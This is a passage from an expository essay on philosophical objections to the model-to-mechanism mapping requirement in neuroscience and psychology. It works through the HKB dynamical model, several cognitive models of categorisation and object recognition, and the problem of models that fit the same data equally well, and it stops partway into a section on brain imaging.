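# Explanation Without Mechanisms: Objections to the Model-to-Mechanism Mapping Requirement

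## The requirement that an explanatory model map onto a mechanism

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing what its parts do and how they fit together. A physiologist, for example, explains how the heart pumps by describing the muscle of its chambers, the valves between them and the timing of the contractions. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the "new mechanists" has held that much of biology and neuroscience explains in this way. In 2011 two of them, David Kaplan and Carl Craver, proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only if things in the model correspond to things in the mechanism behind the phenomenon. This is usually called the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Critics point to models in neuroscience and psychology that seem to explain very well without any such correspondence, or without any that the modellers intended.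 The disagreement matters in practice because a scientist who accepts 3M will think some models need further work that other scientists would consider complete.

### What the new mechanists mean by a mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces the movement to work published between 1993 and 2000 by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, by Stuart Glennan, and by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver. Their definitions differ in wording, but Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, finds that they roughly agree that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. His example, a favourite of mechanists, is the lasting increase in the strength of a connection between two nerve cells. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to receptors on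 the receiving cell and opens a channel there. A magnesium ion blocks the channel while the receiving cell is quiet, but frequent activity drives the ion out. Calcium then flows in and sets off a chain of reactions that leads the cell to make more receptors of another type, which strengthens the connection.

A mechanism depends on how its parts are arranged, so the same molecules jumbled together would not produce the same behavior. This dependence separates a mechanism from what Povich calls an aggregate. The concentration of a fluid, for example, stays the same however one shuffles the particles. A mechanism also need not be a machine. As Hochstein explains in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, the new mechanists do not require the parts to have sharp boundaries or a single location, or the whole to have a purpose. This breadth has a drawback, because the wider the notion of a mechanism, the easier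 it becomes to find one for any given model to map onto.

### Describing and explaining

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel worked out an account on which explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature together with the circumstances. This ties explanation closely to prediction, which caused problems. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, and saying that opium always puts people to sleep doesn't explain why it does. The new mechanists argued that such answers leave out whatever brings the phenomenon about.

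Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, carries the point over from laws to models. Ptolemy's astronomy set the planets on circles that turned upon other circles, and with it an astronomer could work out where a planet would appear in the night sky. Nobody now believes that the circles explain why the planets move. Craver adds a machine of toy construction parts that plays noughts and crosses unbeatably, and whose gears reveal nothing about how people play. A model which reproduces a phenomenon and goes no further he calls a phenomenal model. (He puts at least parts of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse in this class, which other philosophers dispute.)

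Craver concedes that examples cannot settle the matter, because a stubborn opponent could always answer that Ptolemy's model does explain. He therefore offers a practical argument based on James Woodward's idea that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. These counterfactual questions ask how the explanandum, the fact or pattern to be explained, would have differed if something else had been different. The barometer fails this test because pushing its needle by hand does not change the weather. A phenomenal model does better, since it summarises how outputs vary with inputs. But a model of the mechanism shows why they vary that way, and therefore also when the relation would break down and where one might intervene to change it.

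As evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees that had learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli then placed the peanut beside a small trap in the floor of the tube. Three of seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this even when he turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly at the top. They had learned a rule that worked without understanding why. As Craver says, this evidence is indirect. It shows that knowing a regularity is less useful than knowing how the thing operates, but it provides little evidence on whether knowledge of parts is the *only* kind that answers further counterfactual questions.

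Both sides nevertheless accept the counterfactual test. Povich lists Mazviita Chirimuuta, Collin Rice and Daniel Weiskopf among the non-mechanists who accept both this test and the related demand that an explanation help us control the phenomenon. He adds that, other things being equal, a model has more explanatory power when it answers more of the relevant questions. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model can do well on this test without describing a mechanism.

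### The two clauses, and an invented animal

Under this requirement, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon. The dependencies among those variables in the model's equations must correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's parts.

An invented case shows what each clause demands. Suppose that a small sea animal pulls back whenever something touches it, and pulls back less each time: 8 millimetres, then 4, then 2, then 1. One biologist fits a curve,

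R(n) = 8 × (1/2)^(n − 1),

where R(n) is the retraction in millimetres on the nth touch. The fit is perfect and the model fails both clauses. The letter n counts touches and R measures the outcome, and nothing in the equation stands for anything inside the animal.

Another biologist proposes that a sensory neuron holds a store S of a chemical transmitter, that each touch releases half of whatever is left, and that the muscle shortens by one millimetre for each unit q released:

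q(n) = S(n)/2

S(n + 1) = S(n) − q(n)

R(n) = q(n)

If the store begins with 16 units, the retractions are again 8, 4, 2 and 1 millimetres, so we cannot tell the two models apart by ordinary touching. But if the animal really has such a store, and it drains and drives the muscle in this way, the transmitter model meets both clauses. It also lets us answer questions that the curve does not. If the store had held 32 units, the first retraction would have been 16 millimetres. If a drug had cut the release to a quarter of the store, the first three retractions would have been 4, 3 and 2.25 millimetres.

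Suppose instead that the retraction shrinks because the muscle tires, while the neuron releases the same amount of transmitter every time. The equations still give the right numbers, but S corresponds to nothing that runs down, so the model fails the clause about variables. Mechanists call this a how-possibly model because it describes a mechanism that might have produced the phenomenon. Craver's example is the slide rule, which multiplies correctly but does not show how most people multiply.

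Or suppose that the store is real, and a careless modeller notices that the amount left in it after each touch always equals the retraction just made: 8 units after 8 millimetres, 4 after 4. He writes S(n + 1) = R(n). The variables all name real things and the numbers are right, but the equation makes the transmitter depend on the movement of the muscle. If someone prevented the animal from retracting at the first touch, the equation would imply an empty store, when the store would actually be half full. The model therefore fails the clause about equations. Craver makes the same point about mathematical models in general. One can always rewrite an equation to put any variable on the left, so the mathematics alone can't show which quantity is the cause. A pendulum's length fixes its period, for example, but the same formula can be rearranged to give the length from the period.

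The founding papers differ in how strictly they word the requirement. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that models explain "to the extent that" they describe the responsible mechanisms, which suggests that explanation comes in degrees. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains "only if" there is a plausible mapping, which suggests a threshold. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, later adopt a low threshold, requiring a model of how a system works to reveal some, but not necessarily all, details of the underlying mechanism. Many of the models that critics have offered as counterexamples meet this threshold.

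### Sketches, abstraction and idealization

Most real models lie between the bare curve and a full description of the mechanism. Craver calls the incomplete ones mechanism sketches, which characterise some of the parts, activities or organisation but leave gaps. Question marks and empty boxes in a diagram show where the gaps are, whereas filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide them. If our biologist had written that the neuron "processes" each touch less strongly than the last, he would have named a job without indicating what does it. Mechanists grant that a sketch explains in part.

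Incompleteness is a different fault from being wrong or untested. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011), a critic of the mechanists, adopts Craver's useful practice of grading models on two separate scales, one running from sketches to complete models and the other from how-possibly to how-actually. Povich explains that one improves a sketch by adding to it, but improves the standing of a how-possibly model by testing it, which may leave the model itself unchanged. In 2006 Craver treated phenomenal models as the limiting case of a sketch, one that consists entirely of gaps. The definition that Siegel and Craver now endorse treats them as a separate kind of model, which gives the inputs, the outputs and whatever modifies these, but none of the causal structure inside. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*,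 discusses a similar class, "global models", which are single input–output principles that treat the system as an opaque box.

Abstraction omits detail without asserting anything false. The transmitter model, for example, is abstract in that it never identifies the transmitter. Idealization deliberately introduces a falsehood. It is convenient to write as if a store of transmitter could halve forever, but real neurons release transmitter in packets, so it could not. Abstraction poses little problem for the mapping requirement, but idealization is harder to accommodate because a deliberate falsehood corresponds to nothing in the mechanism. A mechanist therefore has to argue that the rest of the model provides the explanation. Povich argues roughly this when he accepts idealized models to the extent that they capture relevant aspects of the mechanism.

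Critics of the requirement draw much of their material from multiple realization, in which different mechanisms carry out the same function or computation. Suppose that a second species shows the same halving of its retraction, but because channels in its sensory neuron close one after another, while its store of transmitter never runs down. The curve then fits both species, but the transmitter model fits only the first. Someone who wants to know why both species behave alike may consider the transmitter irrelevant.

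### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

The two clauses do not imply that a model explains more if it maps more of the mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross distinguishes the mapping requirement from the further claim that a model explains better as it includes more relevant detail, and she attributes both to Kaplan and Craver. Kaplan's own wording in 2011 was even looser: the more accurate and detailed model explains better, all other things being equal. Chirimuuta calls this "the more details the better" and objects that some models in neuroscience explain precisely because they leave out the mechanistic details.

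Craver denies that he ever held the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports correspondence in which he points to his 2006 paper, where he granted that an ideally complete description would be unwieldy and that people omit details for good practical reasons. This concedes less than it appears to, because if details are omitted only to help readers with limited memories, a reader with a better memory would still do best with the complete description. Chirimuuta's objection was that omitting details can improve the explanation itself.

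Craver and Kaplan went further in their 2020 paper on the norms of completeness. According to Hochstein, they explained that a model explains more when it identifies more of a mechanism's *relevant* features, and that adding true details for their own sake does not help. Boone and Piccinini give omission a larger role in *Mechanistic Abstraction*. On their account, even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction, because we identify the components and causal powers that produce a suitably general phenomenon by leaving things out. An explanation of the halving in both of our species should then omit whatever the species do not share.

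In this form the claim is much harder to attack, but it now depends heavily on what counts as "relevant", which depends on what is being explained. The size of the store is plainly relevant to why this animal moved 8 millimetres, but it may be irrelevant to why animals respond less and less to a harmless touch. Hochstein complains that the revision does not address whether the models neuroscientists regard as explanatory represent even the relevant features. He also notes that Chirimuuta had made a second claim, that some explanations in neuroscience are of a distinct, non-mechanistic kind. The revision is compatible with this second claim.

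### Non-mechanistic and non-causal

Much confusion has come from treating "non-mechanistic" as if it meant "non-causal". Siegel and Craver imagine a girl, Anna, who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas without mentioning molecules. It still indicates how the volume would have differed had she heated the gas less, and the heating did cause the pop, so this is a causal explanation that describes no mechanism. Siegel and Craver call an explanation by earlier causes *etiological* and an explanation by parts and their organisation *constitutive*. If Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law doesn't help her, since it only restates in symbols what she wants to understand.

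Non-causal explanations are a separate kind. Nine coins cannot be divided equally between two purses because nine is an odd number, but its oddness does not act on the coins. Some of the critics' cases resemble this one, while others are causal but lack parts, so it is useful to ask which kind each case is.

Mechanists also use the distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation to answer an objection from Woodward and Michael Rescorla. Both argue that mechanists must deny explanatory power to the gas law and to much of psychology, where models often capture how an outcome depends on its causes without any neural detail. Siegel and Craver reply that whether such a model explains depends on what one wants to explain. The fitted curve for our sea animal can help explain why the animal barely moved at the fourth touch, since it had already been touched three times. The curve cannot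 explain why repeated touching shrinks the retraction, because that is the pattern it describes.

This seems right, but it narrows the requirement considerably, since 3M now governs only constitutive questions. Siegel and Craver call it an apparent truism that a phenomenon does not explain itself, and they have met little opposition on this point. The requirement goes further, implying that an answer to a constitutive question only redescribes the phenomenon unless it gives information about parts and their organisation. A critic may reject this implication while accepting the truism.

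### Two replies to every counterexample

Mechanists usually answer a model that seems to explain without mapping in one of two ways. One is to say that the model does map, only abstractly. In *Moving parts*, Kaplan argues that the equations of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how quantities change over time, describe the temporal features of activities in mechanisms. Siegel and Craver give the same answer to Woodward's example of a network of simple connected units that recovers a whole memory from a fragment. They allow that the network gives a constitutive explanation, however incomplete, if it captures how the real memory system is organised, even though it specifies no particular neural parts. Povich supports this answer by arguing that readers came to expect every mechanistic explanation to look like a machine diagram because early mechanists illustrated their view with such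 diagrams. A differential equation might convey the same information about a mechanism equally well.

Mechanists may instead say that the model only describes rather than explains. If the units of the memory network correspond to nothing in the brain, and the network merely reproduces inputs and outputs, Siegel and Craver liken it to the doctor who explains a sleeping pill by its "dormitive virtue".

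Each reply is reasonable in some cases, but together they let the mechanist accommodate any model, which should make us suspicious. If a model is widely thought to explain, the mechanist can say that it maps after all, and if it can't be mapped, that it never explained. The replies avoid this problem only if mechanists establish whether a model maps before deciding whether it explains, and do so by independent means, such as recording from the parts in question. The standard for mapping must also not be too loose. Michael Silberstein, whom Hochstein quotes, warns that the idea of a mechanism threatens to become trivial if mechanists stop insisting that a system can be broken down into localised parts. Povich answers that even a permissive notion still excludes aggregates. That is true, but it excludes little, since brains and their circuits are hardly ever mere aggregates.

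### Trained neural networks

The same questions arise about artificial neural networks. Such a network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network uses, and the engineers who trained it often do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify this procedure. Researchers look for internal parts (single units, patterns of activity across many units, groups of connected units) that carry particular information or perform particular steps, and they test a proposal by altering the part and observing how the network's behaviour changes.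 Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every weight, but they still cannot tell from the weights alone how the network works. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that surprisingly few biological details matter for modelling the brain. It claims that a network trained to solve a task, with limits on energy and space and no negative firing rates, predicts brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons. The paper presents this approach as a step towards common ground with interpretability.

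## Models fitted to behaviour

Several well-known counterexamples to the mapping requirement are models that researchers have tested mainly against behaviour, such as how people move their fingers, which objects they recognise and how they sort things into categories. Some are dynamical models, which use differential equations to describe how a few quantities change. Others are cognitive models, which divide a mental capacity into internal steps, such as storing an example and comparing a new object with it. The most discussed dynamical model has no internal parts. Cognitive models have many, but it is often unclear whether parts of the brain correspond to them.

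### Two wagging fingers

In Scott Kelso's experiments in the early 1980s, people wagged both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At low speeds, people can keep up either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers mirror each other, moving inwards together and then outwards together. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. Kelso asked people to begin with one pattern and then sped up the metronome. People who began in-phase stayed that way, but those who began anti-phase slipped into the in-phase pattern at a critical speed without meaning to. They did not slip back when the metronome slowed again.

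In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described all this with an equation for one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. The in-phase pattern has φ = 0° and the anti-phase pattern has φ = 180°. The equation, usually known as HKB, is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. The term with a draws the fingers towards the in-phase pattern and away from the anti-phase one, while the term with b draws them towards whichever is nearer. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

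Both sines are zero at 0° and at 180°, so either pattern could in principle continue forever. But a pencil could in principle stand on its point forever too. A pattern lasts in practice only if small disturbances die away. Suppose that the fingers are almost anti-phase, with φ equal to 180° plus a small error ε, measured in radians. Then sin φ is approximately −ε and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε, so the equation becomes

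dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

The error shrinks if 4b is larger than a, and grows if 4b is smaller. The anti-phase pattern therefore loses its stability when b/a falls below 1/4. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, at low speed, the right-hand side is −ε, so the fingers recover from a slip. At high speed, with b = 0.2, it is +0.2ε, so any slip grows until the fingers are in phase. Near 0° the same calculation gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, which always shrinks the error. This is why people do not switch back when the metronome slows down. The anti-phase pattern becomes stable again, but the in-phase pattern was never unstable, so nothing drives them out of it.

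The equation can be rewritten as dφ/dt = −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ). The bracket is zero where cos φ = −a/4b, and these points mark how far a disturbance can push the fingers before they fail to return to the anti-phase pattern. When b/a is 0.5, the points are 120° and 240°, so the pattern survives a push of up to 60° either way. At 0.3 it survives a push of only about 34°, and at 0.25 it survives none. The pattern should therefore become shakier and recover more slowly before it breaks down. Kelso and his colleagues later observed both effects.

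### Whether the equation explains the switch

In 2008 Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued that dynamical models like this one explain behaviour without describing a mechanism. Nigel Stepp, Chemero and Michael Turvey defended the same view in 2011. On their account, which some philosophers call strong dynamicism, a dynamical explanation shows that one could have predicted the phenomenon from local conditions and a general law-like principle. This is close to Hempel's account of explanation. The equation also has some claim to pass the test that both sides accept, because one can use it to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the metronome had been slower or someone had nudged a finger.

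The equation also applies to coordination between two people. Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Turvey asked pairs of people to sit and each swing a lower leg while watching each other. At higher speeds, the pairs also switched from the anti-phase pattern to the in-phase one, although only sight connected them. A description of the nerves that link one person's hands could not explain what the fingers and the pairs of legs have in common.

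Kaplan and Craver replied in 2011 that HKB is only a compact description of behaviour. Relative phase and the speed of the wagging both describe what the fingers do. They argue that neither variable stands for a part of the system that makes the fingers move this way, and that the equation does not describe how such parts relate to each other. HKB therefore fails both clauses of the mapping requirement. They add that the modellers never intended it to describe a mechanism. Kaplan later complained that dynamicists revive explanation by law without answering the old objections to it, and write as if any correct differential equation were a law.

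The barometer objection, the most familiar of those, does not apply very well here. Moving a barometer's needle has no effect on the storm, whereas speeding up the metronome makes people switch. "Because the metronome passed the critical speed" is a good causal answer to why someone's fingers fell into step halfway through a session, and the equation supports it. In Siegel and Craver's terms, this is an etiological explanation, to which the mapping requirement does not apply.

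The equation is much less useful for explaining why speed harms one pattern and not the other. According to HKB, the reason is that b/a falls as speed rises, but Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose this dependence to fit the behaviour. In the same paper, they partly answered the question by deriving the equation from two linked oscillators, one for each finger, whose swings get smaller as they get faster. This version also predicts, testably, that a person who kept the swings wide should be able to hold the anti-phase pattern at higher speeds. It still cannot be used to work out the effect of numbing a finger or cutting the fibres between the two halves of the brain.

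Dynamicists have a better argument when they appeal to generality, because they are then explaining why systems with different parts behave alike. Part of the reason they behave alike is mathematical. If it makes no difference which finger (or leg) we call the left one, and φ repeats with every cycle, then sin φ and sin 2φ are the simplest terms that can produce two stable patterns, one of which disappears. This argument does not depend on how well the model fits behaviour. Ross defends a reduced model of the neuron on related mathematical grounds.

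Other philosophers take intermediate positions. Carlos Zednik holds that HKB resembles an explanation by law but that other dynamical models describe mechanisms. One of these is Randall Beer's analysis of a simulated agent that catches some falling objects and avoids others. Beer's equations describe the agent's small neural network, its body and its surroundings, and how each affects the others. Kaplan and Bechtel see dynamical and mechanistic explanation as complementary. A biologist usually cannot tell from a list of the parts of a cell's daily clock whether they will oscillate, and needs equations to show what the parts do together. On this view, HKB is an incomplete explanation because it does not identify the parts that produce the behaviour.

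Holger Lyre goes further and argues that HKB already satisfies the mapping requirement. Fingers, bones and muscles belong to whatever mechanism coordinates the movement, so the phase relation between the fingers is a relation between parts of that mechanism. Kaplan and Craver distinguish features of the behaviour from features of the mechanism, but Lyre thinks this distinction doesn't hold here. He adds that nobody yet has a full account of the mechanism, so it is too early to say that nothing in it matches the equation.

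Lyre is right that a quantity can belong to both the behaviour and the mechanism. But if that is enough for mapping, the requirement becomes very easy to satisfy. The sea animal's retraction, discussed in the previous section, is also a movement of a body part, yet the curve fitted to it was a clear example of mere description. HKB has one advantage over that curve, because in HKB the present value of φ helps to determine how φ changes next. When a person recovers from a nudge to one finger, the nudge affects what follows, much as the equation implies. But that effect might depend on the felt position of the fingers, on sight, or on signals inside the brain that the nudge also disturbed. HKB is compatible with all of these, so it satisfies the mapping requirement only minimally, if at all.

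### Three models of recognising and sorting

Cognitive models include far more assumptions about what happens inside a person. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf bases his case on three of them. He says that all three have components connected by arrows that stand for causes, and he argues that the models are causal without being mechanistic.

John Hummel and Irving Biederman's JIM (short for "John and Irv's Model") is a model of how people recognise objects from different viewpoints. It represents an object as an arrangement of simple solid shapes called geons, such as blocks, cones and cylinders. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle at the side, while a bucket has the handle on top. JIM is a seven-layer network. The first layer detects the edges in a line drawing. The next finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, and later layers use these to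 work out each geon's shape, size and orientation and its position relative to the others. The last layer identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognises objects well when a picture is larger, shifted or mirror-reversed, and less well when the picture is rotated in its own plane. The match with human vision is incomplete, though, because finding axes of symmetry is a hard problem and Hummel and Biederman supplied the axes by hand.

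John Kruschke's ALCOVE is a model of how people sort things into categories. It stores every example it has met as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size and colour, and it compares each new object with all of them. A weight on each dimension represents how much attention that dimension receives. The usual rule, which comes from earlier work by Robert Nosofsky, makes similarity fall off exponentially with distance:

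similarity = e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between two objects on two dimensions, and w₁ and w₂ are the attention weights. (The full rule also has a constant for how sharply similarity falls, which is set to 1 here.)

Suppose that a forager remembers an edible mushroom of size 1 and darkness 1, and a poisonous one of size 3 and darkness 3. She now finds a mushroom of size 1 and darkness 3, which matches the edible one in size and the poisonous one in darkness. If she attends equally to both properties, with weights of 0.5, each remembered mushroom lies at a distance of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both similarities are e^−1, or about 0.37, so she is equally likely to choose either category. Now let her attend mostly to size, with a weight of 0.8, and leave 0.2 for darkness. The distance to the edible mushroom becomes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the similarity rises to 0.67. The distance to the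 poisonous one becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the similarity drops to 0.20. If the probability of choosing a category is simply its share of the total similarity, she now judges the mushroom edible with a probability of 0.67/0.87, or about 77%. Swapping the weights brings this down to about 23%. Her memories and the mushroom are the same throughout, and only her attention has shifted. (ALCOVE's own rule for turning similarity into choices is more elaborate, but attention works in the same way.)

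SUSTAIN, by Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis, also weights dimensions by attention. But it usually merges similar examples into clusters that record typical values, instead of storing each example separately. The clusters compete, and the one most like the new object supplies whatever is missing, such as the name of the category. An object that doesn't fit the pattern can get its own cluster. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN thus involve different claims about memory, although both match many of the same results on how people learn categories.

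### Components with no counterpart in the brain

According to Weiskopf, modellers use at least three techniques that break the correspondence between the parts of a model and the parts of a brain. One is reification, in which they treat something as a stable object when no such object exists. For example, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter built a model of sentence comprehension in which every operation draws on a limited supply of "activation". The brain contains no such single substance. Activation stands in for the supply of transmitters, the metabolic support of the tissue, the state of its connections and other factors. Grouping these together still helps to explain why a brain injury, or a very long sentence, impairs comprehension.

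Functional abstraction means dividing a system by what gets done rather than by where it happens. JIM has separate networks for corners, axes and filled regions, but the visual cortex may not have three separate maps for them. Weiskopf thinks this would not refute JIM, as long as some stable pattern of brain activity carries the information and has the right causes and effects. Similarly, the attention weights in ALCOVE have a definite place in the model's diagram, but attention may influence categorisation without acting at any one place in the brain.

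In fictionalization, the modeller adds a component that they know is unreal but that the model needs to run properly. JIM must keep track of which features belong to which geon, and does this by making the cells for one geon's features fire in synchrony. Special connections called fast enabling links synchronize the cells by carrying signals at infinite speed. Hummel and Biederman admit that this speed is false, but they expect to keep the links in later versions.

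Infinitely fast links can't correspond to anything in a mechanism, so they seem to be a problem for mechanists. Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that a component may be essential for running a model without contributing anything to the explanation. The links stand in for whatever really binds features together. They also raise the useful question of whether real neurons can synchronise without making each other more or less active. Weiskopf himself grants that something in the brain does what the links do, so he and Povich largely agree on this case. JIM's substantive claim is that synchrony groups the features, and the instant links are a convenient way of producing synchrony. Reified and functionally abstract components are harder for the mechanist to set aside, because much of the explanation depends on them.

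Weiskopf argues that these models still meet mechanists' own standards for explanations. They can be used to answer counterfactual questions, as in the mushroom example. Craver requires the parts of a mechanism to have stable properties, to be detectable in several independent ways, to be open to manipulation and to occur in normal conditions. Attention meets all four requirements. It can be detected in how people categorise things, how similar they judge them to be and what they fail to notice, and an experimenter can shift it with rewards or disrupt it with distractions.

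Weiskopf also defends these models on the grounds that researchers can run them as programs, change their settings and even damage them artificially. This is weaker evidence, because damaging a program shows what the model implies, whether or not the model is correct. The experiments that manipulate people's attention provide better support, because they change the thing that the model is about.

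### Functional analysis as an unfinished mechanism

Weiskopf's argument belongs to an older dispute about psychology. In the 1980s Robert Cummins described a kind of explanation called functional analysis, which accounts for a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. For example, if you stare at a bright light and then look at a wall, the afterimage seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. Cummins explains this by supposing that people can register the size of an image on the retina, estimate the distance to a surface and compute an apparent size from the two. These are capacities of the whole person, and the analysis does not assign them to parts of the brain.

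In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that such analyses are mechanism sketches. Something must exercise each of the simpler capacities. If components of the system do, the analysis describes part of a mechanism but leaves out what the components are like. If the capacities have no connection with components, nothing distinguishes the correct analysis from an arbitrary way of dividing up the same behaviour. They conclude that psychology doesn't have a separate kind of explanation, and that its explanations are incomplete descriptions of the mechanisms that neuroscientists study.

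In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf rejects both the claim that psychological explanations are mechanistic and the claim that they are sketches of mechanisms. His argument against the first claim concerns space. A biologist's drawing of the junction between two nerve cells shows the rough positions and sizes of its parts, because the junction would not work if they were elsewhere. In a psychologist's diagram of boxes and arrows, the length of an arrow and the position of a box have no meaning. Weiskopf compares this with the economy, where one can understand how a central bank influences commercial banks by setting the rate at which they borrow without asking where "the market" is located.

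In the comments on Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Piccinini replied that mechanistic models leave out many things, which can include spatial relations, although a model without them is sketchier. Weiskopf responded that a model is a sketch only if it lacks something it ought to have, and cognitive models were never meant to give locations. Another commenter doubted that modellers should have the final decision about what a model should explain, because if they can choose in advance which aspects of a phenomenon their model has to cover, they can protect it from any rival that explains more.

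The commenter's worry is a good one, and the modeller's stated aims can't settle the matter. But Piccinini's reply has its own weakness, because he and Craver also allow a part to be too spread out to describe neatly in practice. The looser the idea of a part becomes, the stronger Silberstein's warning about triviality becomes.

In discussing sketches, Weiskopf distinguishes two ways of improving a model. A researcher can fill in a vague box by working out what information it uses, in what form, and the order of its operations. Or she can move down a level and ask what in the brain implements the box. He argues that only the first corrects a deficiency in the cognitive model, while the second answers a new question. All explanations stop at some level, and we don't call an account of nerve cells a sketch just because it leaves out quarks.

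His main example is the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974 and Baddeley later extended. One component, the phonological loop, briefly stores the sounds of words and refreshes them by silent rehearsal. People find it harder to recall similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map", than words like "pit, day, cow", whereas similarity of meaning makes no difference. The disadvantage disappears if people read the words while repeating an irrelevant word aloud. According to the model, this is because the repetition occupies the rehearsal process that would otherwise turn print into sound. Background speech, even in an unfamiliar language, also interferes with memory for written digits. So experimenters can disturb the loop in several ways, each with specific results. A model that only reproduced the average number of words people recall would give no reason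 to expect these results.

David Barrett defends psychology's independence on similar grounds. He takes Piccinini and Craver to be saying that nobody has adequate reason to accept a functional analysis until neuroscience supports it, and he thinks the working-memory experiments show otherwise. He also denies that a science loses its independence when another science constrains it. If geologists find that an island broke away from the mainland 20,000 years ago, biologists must fit their account of the island's species to that date, but nobody concludes from this that evolutionary explanations are incomplete geological explanations.

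### Models that fit equally well

Piccinini and Craver's worry about arbitrary divisions remains, however, because quite different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. An experiment by Saul Sternberg illustrates this. Lawrence Shapiro uses it against Piccinini and Craver, and Rumana (2025) discusses it in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. Participants saw a short list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if it had not. If people went through the list in memory and stopped at a match, they would answer faster when there was one. With six numbers, they would need 3.5 comparisons on average when the test number was present and six when it was absent. They took equally long in both cases, so Sternberg concluded that they compared the test number with every item before answering.

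Shapiro points out that this answers the question of why people were no faster when the number was present, without mentioning anything in the brain. Rumana agrees, and tries to save the mechanists' argument by narrowing it. Rumana concedes that the argument fails for questions about why a response had one feature rather than another, and for explanations of general types of behaviour, which different mechanisms might produce. Rumana thinks it succeeds only when someone wants to know every factor that made a difference to a single response. This concedes a lot, because psychologists hardly ever want such a complete explanation of one response.

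Rumana thinks the argument may fail even there. Psychologists want to know how people give *correct* answers, and which answer is correct depends on the instructions and the list, not on anything inside the participant. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, a functional analysis relates a mechanism to something outside it, which a mechanistic explanation doesn't do. Rumana defends only this conditional claim and leaves open whether tasks are independent in this way.

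Sternberg thought that people made the comparisons in Shapiro's example one after another, but the response times could also fit a parallel process. If each comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average, six in a row take 240. Now suppose that all six begin at once but share a fixed capacity, so that one finishes every 40 milliseconds on average and the rest divide up the capacity it frees. The last comparison again finishes after 240 milliseconds. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that, under suitable assumptions, serial and parallel processes of this kind predict exactly the same response times, including their spread.

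More data of the same sort would not help us choose between the serial and parallel models. Suppose we initially think the serial model is twice as likely as the parallel one, and each gives the observed times a probability of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of 2 to 1 by 0.3/0.3, which leaves them at 2 to 1. The odds stay the same for any result that both models predict equally well, however large the experiment. The data can still rule out models that fit badly and support whatever the remaining models have in common. Here both models involve finishing every comparison before answering, so Shapiro's explanation survives, but the response times do not support the claim that people go through the list in order.

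A close fit is also less impressive when a model has many adjustable parameters, because such a model can match many possible results, including ones that never occurred. The fit counts for more when modellers fix the parameters in advance, as when SUSTAIN accounts for several tasks with a single set of values.

Sometimes a different behavioural experiment can decide between the two models. Barrett takes an example from Cummins, who compares two ways of multiplying. A machine that adds 27 to itself 43 times gives the same answer as one that multiplies digit by digit, but it slows down much more as the numbers get larger. An experimenter can therefore identify the method by timing the machine, unless the digit-by-digit machine has been built to wait until the slower one would have finished. Barrett replies that an experimenter might find a way to disable the waiting, and that we would in any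 case need a reason to believe in such a strange machine. Both points are sensible, but they depend on there being a further test that the two models do not both pass, or on our preference for simple hypotheses, and neither is guaranteed.

The problem affects HKB and the cognitive models differently. HKB specifies very little and leaves open what links the fingers, so two theories of the link can both lead to its equation without threatening it. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN include incompatible accounts of how people store what they have learned, so at least one of them must be wrong about any given person's memory for a given category.

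### Using brain scans to choose

Povich argues that researchers can use brain imaging to choose between such models, and that the way they use it shows that JIM, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are mechanism sketches. The studies he cites used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

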